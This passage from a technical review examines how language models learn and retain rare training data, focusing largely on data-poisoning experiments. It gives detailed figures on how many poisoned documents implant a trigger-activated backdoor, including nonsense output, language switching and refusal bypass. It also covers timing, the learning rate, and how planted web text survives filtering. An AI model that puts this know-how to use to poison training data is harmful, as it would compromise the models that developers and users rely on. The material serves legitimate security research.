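Spacing also mattered. Huang and colleagues kept the overall frequency of the comparison task the same but grouped the examples into bursts, with up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Wide gaps between bursts left the model with a higher loss, while short gaps made almost no difference. When bursts were 100 batches apart, larger models retained more of the improvement.

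To look for interference directly, they took the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured the cosine between the direction that would improve performance on the task and the gradient from all the other text in the batch. The cosine was practically zero in the 1-billion-parameter model (0.00008, with a spread of 0.02) and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. When a batch contained examples of the task, its full gradient had a cosine with the task direction of 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model.

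The figure for the smallest of these models does not quite fit the theory, because on average the other text pushed the model towards the task rather than away from it. However, the effect varied widely from batch to batch. Unrelated text seems to disturb the relevant parameters in a small model but mostly leave them alone in a large one. The evidence that small models actually lose the task comes from the retention curves.

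These experiments also don't closely match a small insertion, because even at the lowest frequency a full run includes about 5,000 examples, all teaching the same rule. Huang and colleagues caution that they did not test extreme frequencies, much larger models or models trained far beyond the usual amount of data.

### Abrupt thresholds

If each feature has to beat a competitor to be stored, learning should begin suddenly as a model grows or as the material becomes more frequent. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with the Pythia design. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25 percent of the tokens or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. With 1.28 million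 biographies, a 410-million-parameter model went from near zero accuracy at 30 percent to 80 percent accuracy at 40 percent. Accuracy jumped in the same way when the share of biographies was fixed and the models got larger.

Longer training barely helped. With biographies making up 20 percent of the training data, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, enough for about 3,000 exposures to each biography, and its accuracy was still near zero. Yet if each biography carried about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, storing all 320,000 would have taken only about a tenth of the model's capacity.

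Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. Suppose that the lowest loss on web text for a model of capacity $M$ follows the usual law, $F(M)=C+A M^{-\alpha}$. One more bit of capacity for web text then lowers the loss by $A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$. One bit spent on a fact that makes up a fraction $f$ of the data lowers it by about $f$. Storing the fact pays only if

$$f\gtrsim A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

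A larger model has already learned the most useful parts of the web text, so using extra capacity there improves its predictions less, and learning rarer facts becomes worthwhile. Gu and colleagues predicted from the web-text losses that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact would fall with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.28. They measured an exponent of 1.15 on biographies of different frequencies, which means that a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. They found a similar pattern for real facts in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency, although the slope differed between the families.

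This agrees well with Huang and colleagues' account. Both rank material by how much it lowers the average loss, and both predict that a model below the threshold will fail however long it trains. The worked example also has a threshold, at 10 percent for width three. The transitions look sharper in Gu and colleagues' experiments probably because all the biographies were equally frequent and difficult, so they crossed the threshold together. Gu and colleagues expect a less visible transition in mixed material, where each fact has its own threshold.

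The threshold applies to each fact rather than to the dataset as a whole. For the 70-million-parameter model, 30 percent of the tokens divided among 320,000 people is about one part in a million per person. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by discarding some of the biographies. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million. When they kept only 56 percent of the biographies and repeated those more often, it recalled about 40 percent of the full set. When they kept 62.5 percent, accuracy was again near zero.

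Results from a large dataset of separate facts are therefore a misleading guide to a small insertion, whose documents may all teach the same thing. Exposures below the thresholds may also each leave a small gain that fades before the next, since 3,000 exposures spread over 512 billion tokens are about 170 million tokens apart.

### Faster learning or slower forgetting?

Larger models could hold more rare material because they learn more from each exposure, because they lose less afterwards, or both. In 2022, Tirumala and colleagues reported both effects in models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it first, given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90 percent of a 103-million-token dataset. After further training on other data, the share of tokens still memorised levelled off at a minimum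 that was higher in larger models.

Eichin and colleagues also found that larger Pythia models forget less, but they state that their results contradict the claim that larger models memorise faster.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured memorisation. Tirumala and colleagues also counted tokens that a model can predict without having memorised them, and larger models predict better. This undermines their results on a second, much larger dataset, where they scored each batch as training reached it. Reaching 90 percent accuracy on the small dataset, however, requires memorisation. Eichin and colleagues followed exact sequences instead, but they drew these separately for each model from those it could recite at the end of training, so their timings for different models were not based on the same texts.

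Other experiments support faster learning as the explanation, including Chang and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes, described in the previous section. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that larger Pythia models memorised new material faster in continued pretraining but were slower to extend it correctly to related cases.

Song and Ye's experiments suggest when size should matter. The time their models took to memorise random labels depended almost entirely on $f$, the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels filled:

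$$T\approx 12\,e^{11.1f}\ \text{epochs}$$

By Song and Ye's formula, if a dataset fills half of a model's capacity, doubling the model's size cuts the time needed to memorise the data from about 3,100 epochs to about 190. If the dataset fills 5 percent, doubling the size only cuts the time from 21 epochs to 16. Tirumala and colleagues' small dataset had almost as many tokens as their smallest model had parameters, but less than 1 percent as many as their largest, so a big difference in speed between the two models is expected. A few hundred documents fill a negligible part of any large model, so the formula implies that making the model larger would hardly speed up their memorisation. But Song and Ye trained only on the data to be memorised, so their formula doesn't account for competition with other text.

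The evidence that larger models forget more slowly is stronger, since Tirumala et al., Eichin et al. and Huang et al. all found this with different methods. Slower forgetting also matters more for a text that appears a few times in a long pretraining run, because nearly all of the run consists of updates on other text.

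## How few poisoned documents can implant a behaviour

A few hundred documents take up almost none of a large model's capacity, but this doesn't show that they can change what the model does. Researchers test that with poisoning experiments, in which they train a model on poisoned documents designed to give it an unwanted belief or behaviour. Most experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. A model trained without the documents doesn't react to the trigger in this way, so the researchers can attribute the behaviour to the documents, and they know exactly how many they added.

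### Attacks as a share of the data

Souly, Rando and colleagues review the earlier work in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2021), Wallace and colleagues showed that a fixed phrase can trigger a planted behaviour. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan and colleagues made the language model T5 treat phrases of their choice as negative with only about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples. But the fine-tuning studies of those years did not test how the number of poisoned examples needed changes with the amount of clean data, and they often reported only the poisoned share of the dataset.

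The standard figure for pretraining was 0.1 percent of the data, the share that Zhang and colleagues poisoned to implant several behaviours in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of all sizes on the same number of tokens, so 0.1 percent always meant the same amount of poisoned text, and the results could not show whether the share or the amount mattered. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes the general assumption at the time that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the data. That would make large models hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. With documents of 1,680 tokens, 0.1 percent comes to about 7,100 documents for a model trained on 12 billion tokens and 155,000 for one trained on 260 billion.

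### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size was trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. To vary the amount of data independently of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of the eight resulting combinations, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and they repeated every run with three random seeds.

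The planted behaviour was to produce nonsense after the trigger. Researchers can measure this directly in a pretrained model, whereas many other behaviours show up only after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 openings from unseen texts, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is low for coherent text. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to degrade the text noticeably.

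The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, which raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the table shows the small share of the training data that 250 of them make up.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Average distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
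| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published training curves for each model size, and these are more informative than the final results. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity after the trigger began to climb at all four sizes when training was 20 to 25 percent complete, or after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. With 250, the climb began about 45 percent of the way through training in the 2-billion-parameter model and at 55 to 60 percent in the two larger ones, or after roughly 110 to 150 documents. The models therefore needed about the same number of poisoned documents even when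 these appeared half as often. Results were similar when the amount of clean data varied. In the 600-million-parameter model, the climb began after 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

The number of documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes, and Souly and colleagues call it "near-constant" in their title. They tried only three counts, so the end results place the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250. The true requirement could double from one model size to another within that range without changing those results. The curves show that, with 250 documents, the smallest model was the last to start producing nonsense, after about 190 of them, and that its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more in the larger models.

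The agreement between sizes also has two possible explanations. Model size and the amount of clean data may both matter little, or larger models may learn faster or forget more slowly, which would offset the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data support the first explanation, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smaller model sizes. Several other experiments seem to show that dilution does weaken an insertion, and the next section compares them with this one.

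Perplexity is also an indirect measure of success. It is an average, so it doesn't show how many of the 300 prompts produced the behaviour. Choosing uniformly at random among 200,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 200,000, so a rise of a few hundred means that the models had learned only a rough version of the nonsense, although this was enough to make the samples unreadable.

### A second behaviour, and the number of updates

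Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific change than producing nonsense, which amounts to a collapse of the model's predictions. They taught Pythia 6.9B to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training from a version saved halfway through its original run, which let them vary the training mixture with little compute. This time they could report an attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. They also checked that the model stayed in English when there was no trigger or only a similar-looking phrase.

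The poisoned share in these runs ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. When the researchers plotted the attack success rate against the number of poisoned examples seen so far, runs with different shares followed nearly the same curve. This supports the idea that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, under conditions quite different from those of the main experiment. But the shares were far higher than in that experiment and the runs lasted only a few hundred updates, so the result provides little evidence about very sparse insertions.

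Souly and colleagues put poisoned examples into every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and made them 10, 25 or 50 percent of each poisoned batch. The frequency of poisoned batches hardly affected how many examples the model needed, but it needed more in total when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them. The researchers hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Each batch produces only one update, so packing more examples into a batch uses up more of them per update. Pythia's batches held 1,024 sequences, so a half-poisoned batch contained 512 poisoned examples, more than any model in the main experiment saw in its whole training.

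The number of updates cannot be the only factor. In another test, the researchers took saved versions of the model from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 ordinary batches and trained them on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. With the learning rate held equal, all three had learned the behaviour well after four poisoned batches. The amount of earlier training made no visible difference, but four updates on fully poisoned batches evidently had as much effect as many updates on batches with few poisoned examples. In the main experiment, the poisoned documents were so sparse that nearly all of them probably fell in separate batches. The number of documents was therefore almost the same as the number of updates, so the results cannot separate their effects.

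When the poisoning stopped and clean training continued, the behaviour slowly faded. In the version poisoned near the end of pretraining, the attack success rate fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, the same pattern that Chang and colleagues found for invented facts. All the models started with nearly perfect attack success, but the rate of decay depended on the mixture used for poisoning. One mixture's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three such curves, Souly and colleagues decline to say which mixture's effect lasts longest.

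Further training on clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. That error soon disappeared during clean training, while the response to the real trigger decayed slowly.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also found that, in fine-tuning, the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely on the size of the dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on datasets of up to 100,000 examples so that it would refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In the language-switching version, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 80 percent success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000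 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 percent of the largest.

For Llama, an automatic search for a simple formula gave

$$\text{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, $n$ the total number of examples and $k$ the number of poisoned ones. As $k$ grows, $0.86^k$ shrinks quickly towards zero, and the size of the dataset stops mattering. To reach 60 percent success, the formula requires about 20 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 23 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit as well within the tested range, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

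The design favours this result in one respect, because the additional clean data had little to do with the choice between refusing and complying. For every poisoned example, the researchers included exactly one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, but all the additional data consisted of harmless requests. Adding 100,000 refusals instead might have had more effect.

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20. In Llama, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero when all the harmful examples, poisoned and clean, came first and up to 100,000 harmless ones followed. Clean data can therefore remove a backdoor when it comes after the poisoned examples, even though mixing it in with them doesn't prevent one.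 In the mixed runs, poisoned examples continued until the end of training and restored what the clean data had weakened. The 72 pretrained models were also trained on poisoned documents until the end, so their results don't show how long the behaviour would have lasted after the final one.

Poisoned examples at the very end of fine-tuning worked well if the learning rate was constant and there were at least 100 of them, but worked badly if the learning rate was falling. Schwarzschild and colleagues later found the same pattern with customer records. For reasons that remain unexplained, twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, as if training on harmless requests had made the behaviour harder to learn.

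### Why a backdoor is a favourable case

If the behaviour had faded like Chang and colleagues' facts, the often large gaps between poisoned documents in the main experiment should have mattered. Suppose the smallest and largest models both trained with four million tokens per batch, and each exposure added one unit of effect that faded along the curve from the earlier worked example. The 250 documents would be about 12 steps apart in the smallest model and 260 in the largest. By the end of training, the accumulated effect would be about 84 units in the smallest model and 10 in the largest. Using smaller batches for the smaller model would narrow this difference but not remove it. Souly and colleagues found no such disadvantage for large models. Large models' greater ability to learn and retain rare material may explain part of this, but a backdoor is also easier to retain than an ordinary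 fact.

A few poisoned documents can implant a lasting behaviour partly because the trigger hardly occurs anywhere else. A fact about a town shares its words with thousands of other documents, and updates on those documents can weaken what the model has learned about the town. If the trigger appears only in poisoned documents, no other text trains the model to predict something different after it. The association can still weaken indirectly, because training on ordinary text can change the parameters involved and weight decay shrinks them. Eichin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the rare texts that models retained also conflicted little with other data.

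The response is also simple, and all the documents teach the same one. The nonsense differs from document to document and no model could predict it, so the only useful pattern to learn is that normal text stops after the trigger. The 250 documents therefore work as 250 examples of one rule. In the other experiments, the models didn't have to learn a new skill. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already write German and Llama could already answer questions, so they only had to learn when to do so.

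Learning to respond to a trigger does not worsen the model's predictions on other text. Ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so the predictions there stay the same and training on it does not push the model to unlearn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight standard benchmarks, and no score changed by more than one percentage point. When poison is instead meant to make a model worse at everything, corrupted and clean text pull the same predictions in different directions, so the share of corrupted text is a more natural measure than the number of poisoned documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this general damage by the rise in perplexity on clean text and relates it to the share of corrupted tokens.

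Clean data may even help a model to learn a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers, all requested by a user with the same first name. Another copy of the model had written the lists under instructions to answer only in German, although the lists contained no German words. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without that instruction, it answered in German to 72 percent of prompts containing the name, but not to prompts containing other names. The effect did not appear when they trained for longer on the poisoned lists alone, or when they added clean lists but left the name out of the poisoned ones.

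A simple regression shows how this could happen. Suppose the model attributes the trait to two features, the task and the trigger, with weights $a$ and $b$. The poisoned examples always contain both features and show the trait, while the clean examples contain only the task and don't:

$$a+b=1\quad\text{(poisoned)},\qquad a=0\quad\text{(clean)}$$

From the poisoned examples alone, the model can learn only the combined effect of the task and the trigger, and it may attribute the trait mostly to the task. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so the model learns to attribute the trait entirely to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues propose a more careful version of this explanation. The effect probably matters less in pretraining, where every model reads an enormous amount of text without the trigger. But it may explain why clean text sharpened Pythia's response to the exact trigger,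 although phrases resembling the trigger were presumably rare in that text too.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, approach the question mathematically. They solve a small classifier exactly and ask how conspicuous a trigger must be if a fraction $\pi$ of one class is poisoned. Conspicuousness, $\alpha$, is the distance by which the trigger shifts an input. For a classifier with fixed features, and for one that adapts a feature to the data, the smallest sufficient values scale as

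$$\alpha_{\text{fixed}}\propto\pi^{-1/2},\qquad \alpha_{\text{adaptive}}\propto\pi^{-1/4}$$

If the poisoned fraction $\pi$ falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong in the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. The increase is smaller in the second case because an adaptive network can devote a feature to the trigger, and that feature's response grows with the square of the shift. In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to $\pi^2$, which is negligible when $\pi$ is small.

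Seddik and Seddik suggest that this mechanism is consistent with the constant count, and their experiments on image collections show the same advantage for adaptive networks. But their theory does not predict a constant count. It assumes unlimited data, so it can represent the amount of poison only as a share of the data, and a smaller share always requires a stronger trigger. The share made up by 250 poisoned documents falls by a factor of 43 from Souly and colleagues' smallest dataset to their largest. Under the theory, the trigger would have to be about 2.6 times as strong, yet the same trigger worked throughout. At most, the theory explains why dilution can have only a small effect.

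### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues acknowledge three main limits: they planted only simple behaviours, their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that it is unclear how far the pattern holds for larger models, and that earlier work found it harder to implant more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

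The ratio of training data to parameters may matter as much as model size. None of the 72 models trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3 8B trained on about 1,900. In a run of that length, 250 evenly spread documents would be about 61 billion tokens apart, or about 15,000 steps with batches of four million tokens. If the effect of each exposure faded as fast as the facts studied by Chang and colleagues, only about 5 percent of it would remain by the next exposure. A backdoor probably fades more slowly, but the 2025 experiment does not show how much more slowly.

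The count also covers only documents that reach the model. Developers discard most of the web text they collect, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this process for text that outsiders add to web pages. Of the pages on which such text survived extraction, only 5.5 percent also passed the filters for format, language and quality. Counting pages where outsiders cannot add text, they estimated the overall chance of reaching the training data at 0.13 percent per page. When a developer has another model rewrite the text before training, the rewriting removes planted nonsense, but about two thirds of planted claims written as normal prose survive.

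Later experiments with more complex behaviours found higher thresholds. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that works as an agent. The runs confirmed that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share did not, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded. Close to the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates between 23 and 99.7 percent. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, models often showed the behaviour without the trigger, as expected from the regression argument.

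In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a harmful action during pretraining in agents with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In all five runs with 250 documents, the finished agent never took the action, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. This shows that 250 documents are not always enough, but it doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the behaviour was more demanding and the agents had been through post-training before the test. The documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each by the published shares, so 250 of them held only an eighth as much text as the 250 in the earlier result.

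Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as showing that such behaviours survive post-training, but the only test in that study found that further training weakened them. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of answering German questions in English, the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30 percent. These examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and developers who don't know about a backdoor could do that only by luck.

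## Whether the number of insertions matters or their share of the data

Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough to poison a model whether the corpus had 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, October 2025, reported what looks like the opposite. It found that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the corpus, so a model memorises a password better when it appears once in a small corpus than when it appears once in a large one.

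To compare the two claims, let $R(k,N,P)$ stand for how strongly a model with $P$ parameters retains something that occurs $k$ times among $N$ training tokens. In their strict forms, the claims are

$$R(k,N,P)=F(k)\ \ \text{(count)},\qquad R(k,N,P)=G(k/N)\ \ \text{(share)}$$

If only the count matters, making the corpus five times as large changes nothing. If only the share matters, the insertion then needs five times as many copies to have the same effect. There is plenty of room between these extremes. Suppose that the number of copies needed to reach some fixed level of retention follows

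$$k^*\propto\frac{N^{\,b}}{P^{\,c}}$$

Here $b=0$ means that the number of insertions matters, $b=1$ means that their share of the data matters at a fixed model size, and $c$ measures how much a larger model reduces the number of copies needed. When developers increase data in proportion to parameters, experiments can measure only $b-c$, so a constant count shows only that $b$ and $c$ are equal.

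### The Hubble models

Wei and colleagues trained eight main models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without insertions. The smaller corpus was the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one. The insertions included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests. They inserted each text between 0 and 256 times, choosing the number at random, so the texts with no copies are a fair control for the rest. Before inserting anything, they removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the insertions.

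The insertions totalled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger. Training took 48,000 updates on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger, so a text with 16 copies appeared about every 3,000 updates in the smaller and every 15,000 in the larger.

With the number of copies held equal, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly every task. This rules out the claim that only the number of copies matters for texts of this kind. It doesn't establish that only their share of the data matters, which would also require five times the copies in five times the data to give the same result.

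The larger model memorised more than the smaller one at every number of copies where their results could be told apart. The table shows how well a loss-based test separates inserted texts from omitted ones for the two models trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the chance that a random inserted text has a lower loss than a random omitted one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

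| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Test questions, 1B | Test questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

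The scores for single copies mean very little, because an 8-billion-parameter model that had never trained on the book passages scored 0.52 on the same comparison. At higher counts, model size has a large effect. On book passages, 16 copies had as much effect in the larger model as 64 had in the smaller. The larger model has about seven times as many parameters, and interpolation between the rows for all three kinds of text suggests it needed between a third and a seventh as many copies for the same effect. That puts $c$ somewhere between 0.6 and 1.

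After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could fill in missing details almost perfectly when given the rest of the text, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. With nearly the whole biography as context, this reduced accuracy at picking the missing detail from 100 to 89 percent. With only the name, the larger model did better when trained on paraphrases than on exact copies, at least at high insertion counts. Models trained on paraphrased test questions answered the originals no better than chance.

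A model can also memorise a test question without getting better at similar ones. WinoGrande is a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on questions they had never seen. Passages from popular books were barely easier to memorise than passages from obscure ones. Models with more layers but the same number of parameters memorised slightly more.

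### The same count and share, with different results

In six more runs, Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. The number of copies and their share of the corpus were the same in every run, so if either claim were right, the finished models should have been alike.

A model trained on the insertions only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Saved versions of the quarter-length runs show why: memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose while copies were still being inserted, peaked when they stopped, and then declined.

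Late insertions probably had an advantage partly because the learning rate was still roughly a quarter to a tenth of its peak in the last quarter of these runs. That was high enough for the model to learn from them, unlike at the end of Schwarzschild and colleagues' runs with a falling rate.

Bordt and colleagues found that evenly spread repeats leave the strongest trace, which seems to conflict with the Hubble result. But they scattered each question's copies at random over the whole run, then sorted the questions by the average position of their copies. Questions with a late average still had some earlier copies, so this was a much milder contrast than moving every copy into the last quarter.

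### Test questions in growing corpora

Bordt and colleagues favour the dilution view, and Wei and colleagues present their own finding as a generalisation of it. Yet Bordt and colleagues' experiments also provide some of the best evidence for a near-constant count. They inserted questions from seven standard tests into the training data of models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, then compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 10,000 similar questions they had left out.

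With the corpus fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, training on more data reduced the gain. The Chinchilla guideline is 20 tokens per parameter. When the model trained on twice that amount, twelve copies raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times that amount, the researchers could no longer detect any gain.

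They then scaled up the model and the corpus together, keeping to the Chinchilla ratio. The table shows the accuracy gain over the omitted questions, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11.0 | 25.2 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 15.6 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
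| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 |

The share of the corpus that a question makes up falls by a factor of 13 from the top row to the bottom. Four copies nevertheless have more than twice the effect in the largest model that they have in the smallest, so share alone does not decide the outcome. The decline in the last column is mostly a ceiling effect. Accuracy on the inserted questions was already 95 or 96 percent in every model, while accuracy on the omitted ones rose from 42 to 52 percent.

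Bordt and colleagues reasonably see no clear monotone pattern here. But the absence of a steady decline is relevant to whether count or share matters. These are ordinary test questions with no trigger, and the results for them are similar to those for the backdoor.

### The argument for a constant count

The case for the count claim can be set out as three premises:

1. A fixed number of updates on an insertion is enough to implant it.
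2. Training on clean data does not undo those updates.
3. Larger models learn at least as much from each exposure as smaller ones.

If all three hold, the number of inserted documents that is enough for a small model will also be enough for any larger one, however much clean text the larger one is trained on.

Souly and colleagues' training curves support the first premise, because the planted behaviour began to appear after similar numbers of poisoned documents at all model sizes. The Hubble results at 256 copies also fit it. But the timing runs qualify it, because 256 updates in the first quarter of training were enough to implant a text but not to keep it until the end.

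The premise about clean data is false in general. Twelve copies of a test question left no detectable trace in a small model that trained for long enough, and Souly and colleagues' backdoor faded when they stopped adding poisoned documents and continued training on clean text. Their main experiment, which kept adding poisoned documents until the end of training, supports the weaker premise that clean text doesn't undo the behaviour faster than new poisoned documents build it up, as long as those documents are on average no more than about a billion tokens apart.

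The premise about larger models has the strongest evidence. The Hubble table and Bordt and colleagues' fixed-corpus runs measure what is left at the end of training, so they do not separate faster learning from slower forgetting, but the argument works with either. Souly and colleagues also cite Bowen and colleagues, who had found larger models more susceptible to poisoning during fine-tuning.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of inserted documents needed stayed roughly the same as models grew. If clean data undid nothing and larger models learned more from each document, larger models should need fewer. The researchers note that larger models might be offsetting a small dampening effect from the additional clean data.

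### Can both results be right?

An experiment on forgetting gives some independent support to the idea that larger models offset larger corpora in the experiments that found a constant count. Bordt and colleagues resumed pretraining OLMo models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters after inserting test questions. Stretching the smaller model's forgetting curve by 5.9, the ratio of the parameter counts, made it nearly coincide with the larger model's, which means the larger model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much. If this holds generally, a corpus that grows in proportion to the model leaves the balance between learning and forgetting unchanged.

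This can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data fourfold at a fixed model size, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed between 150 and 250. If their share of the data were what mattered, the number needed would have risen fourfold. Even if dilution caused all of the spread between 150 and 250, $b$ would be no more than about 0.4.

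The length of the run relative to the size of the model is a better candidate. The next table lists the comparisons that change the amount of clean data but keep the model the same, with data given in multiples of the Chinchilla amount.

| Model and insertion | Change in data | Change in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, 1.6B, 4 copies of a question | 0.2 to 1 | Gain falls from 20 to 16 points |
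| Souly and colleagues, 600M and 2B, backdoor | 0.5 to 2 | Little or none |
| Bordt and colleagues, 124M, 12 copies of a question | 1 to 2 | No decline (15 and 18 points) |
| Wei and colleagues, 8B, various texts | 0.7 to 3.7 | Weaker on nearly all tasks |
| Bordt and colleagues, 124M, 12 copies of a question | 2 to 15 | Gain falls from 18 points to nothing detectable |

In the short runs, extra data has little effect on test questions or backdoors. In the first row, the corpus grows more than fourfold. If share were what mattered, this would be like cutting the copies from four to fewer than one, but most of the gain remains. Dilution has a strong effect only in the long runs.

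A crude model shows why this might happen. Suppose that each exposure adds an amount $g$, which lasts for the next $W$ tokens of training and then disappears. With $k$ exposures spread evenly over $N$ tokens, the total at the end is

$$\text{trace}\approx g\,k\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{W}{N}\right)$$

If the run is shorter than $W$, every exposure counts and the trace depends on $k$. If it is longer, only the exposures in the last $W$ tokens count, and the trace depends on $k/N$. The count claim and the share claim would then describe the same process in short and long runs. If $W$ grows in proportion to parameters, as the OLMo curves suggest, the switch from count to share depends on tokens per parameter. Real forgetting is gradual, so the switch should be gradual too.

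Bordt and colleagues use weight decay to estimate an upper limit on this memory in large training runs. They calculate that updates from the first 40 percent of OLMo-7B's training and the first 10 percent of Llama 3 405B's did not contribute directly to the final parameters. They infer that the models have probably forgotten the data from those periods, although they could not test this on Llama. If they are right, 250 documents would no longer be sufficient if a small model trained for long enough.

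#### Competing data

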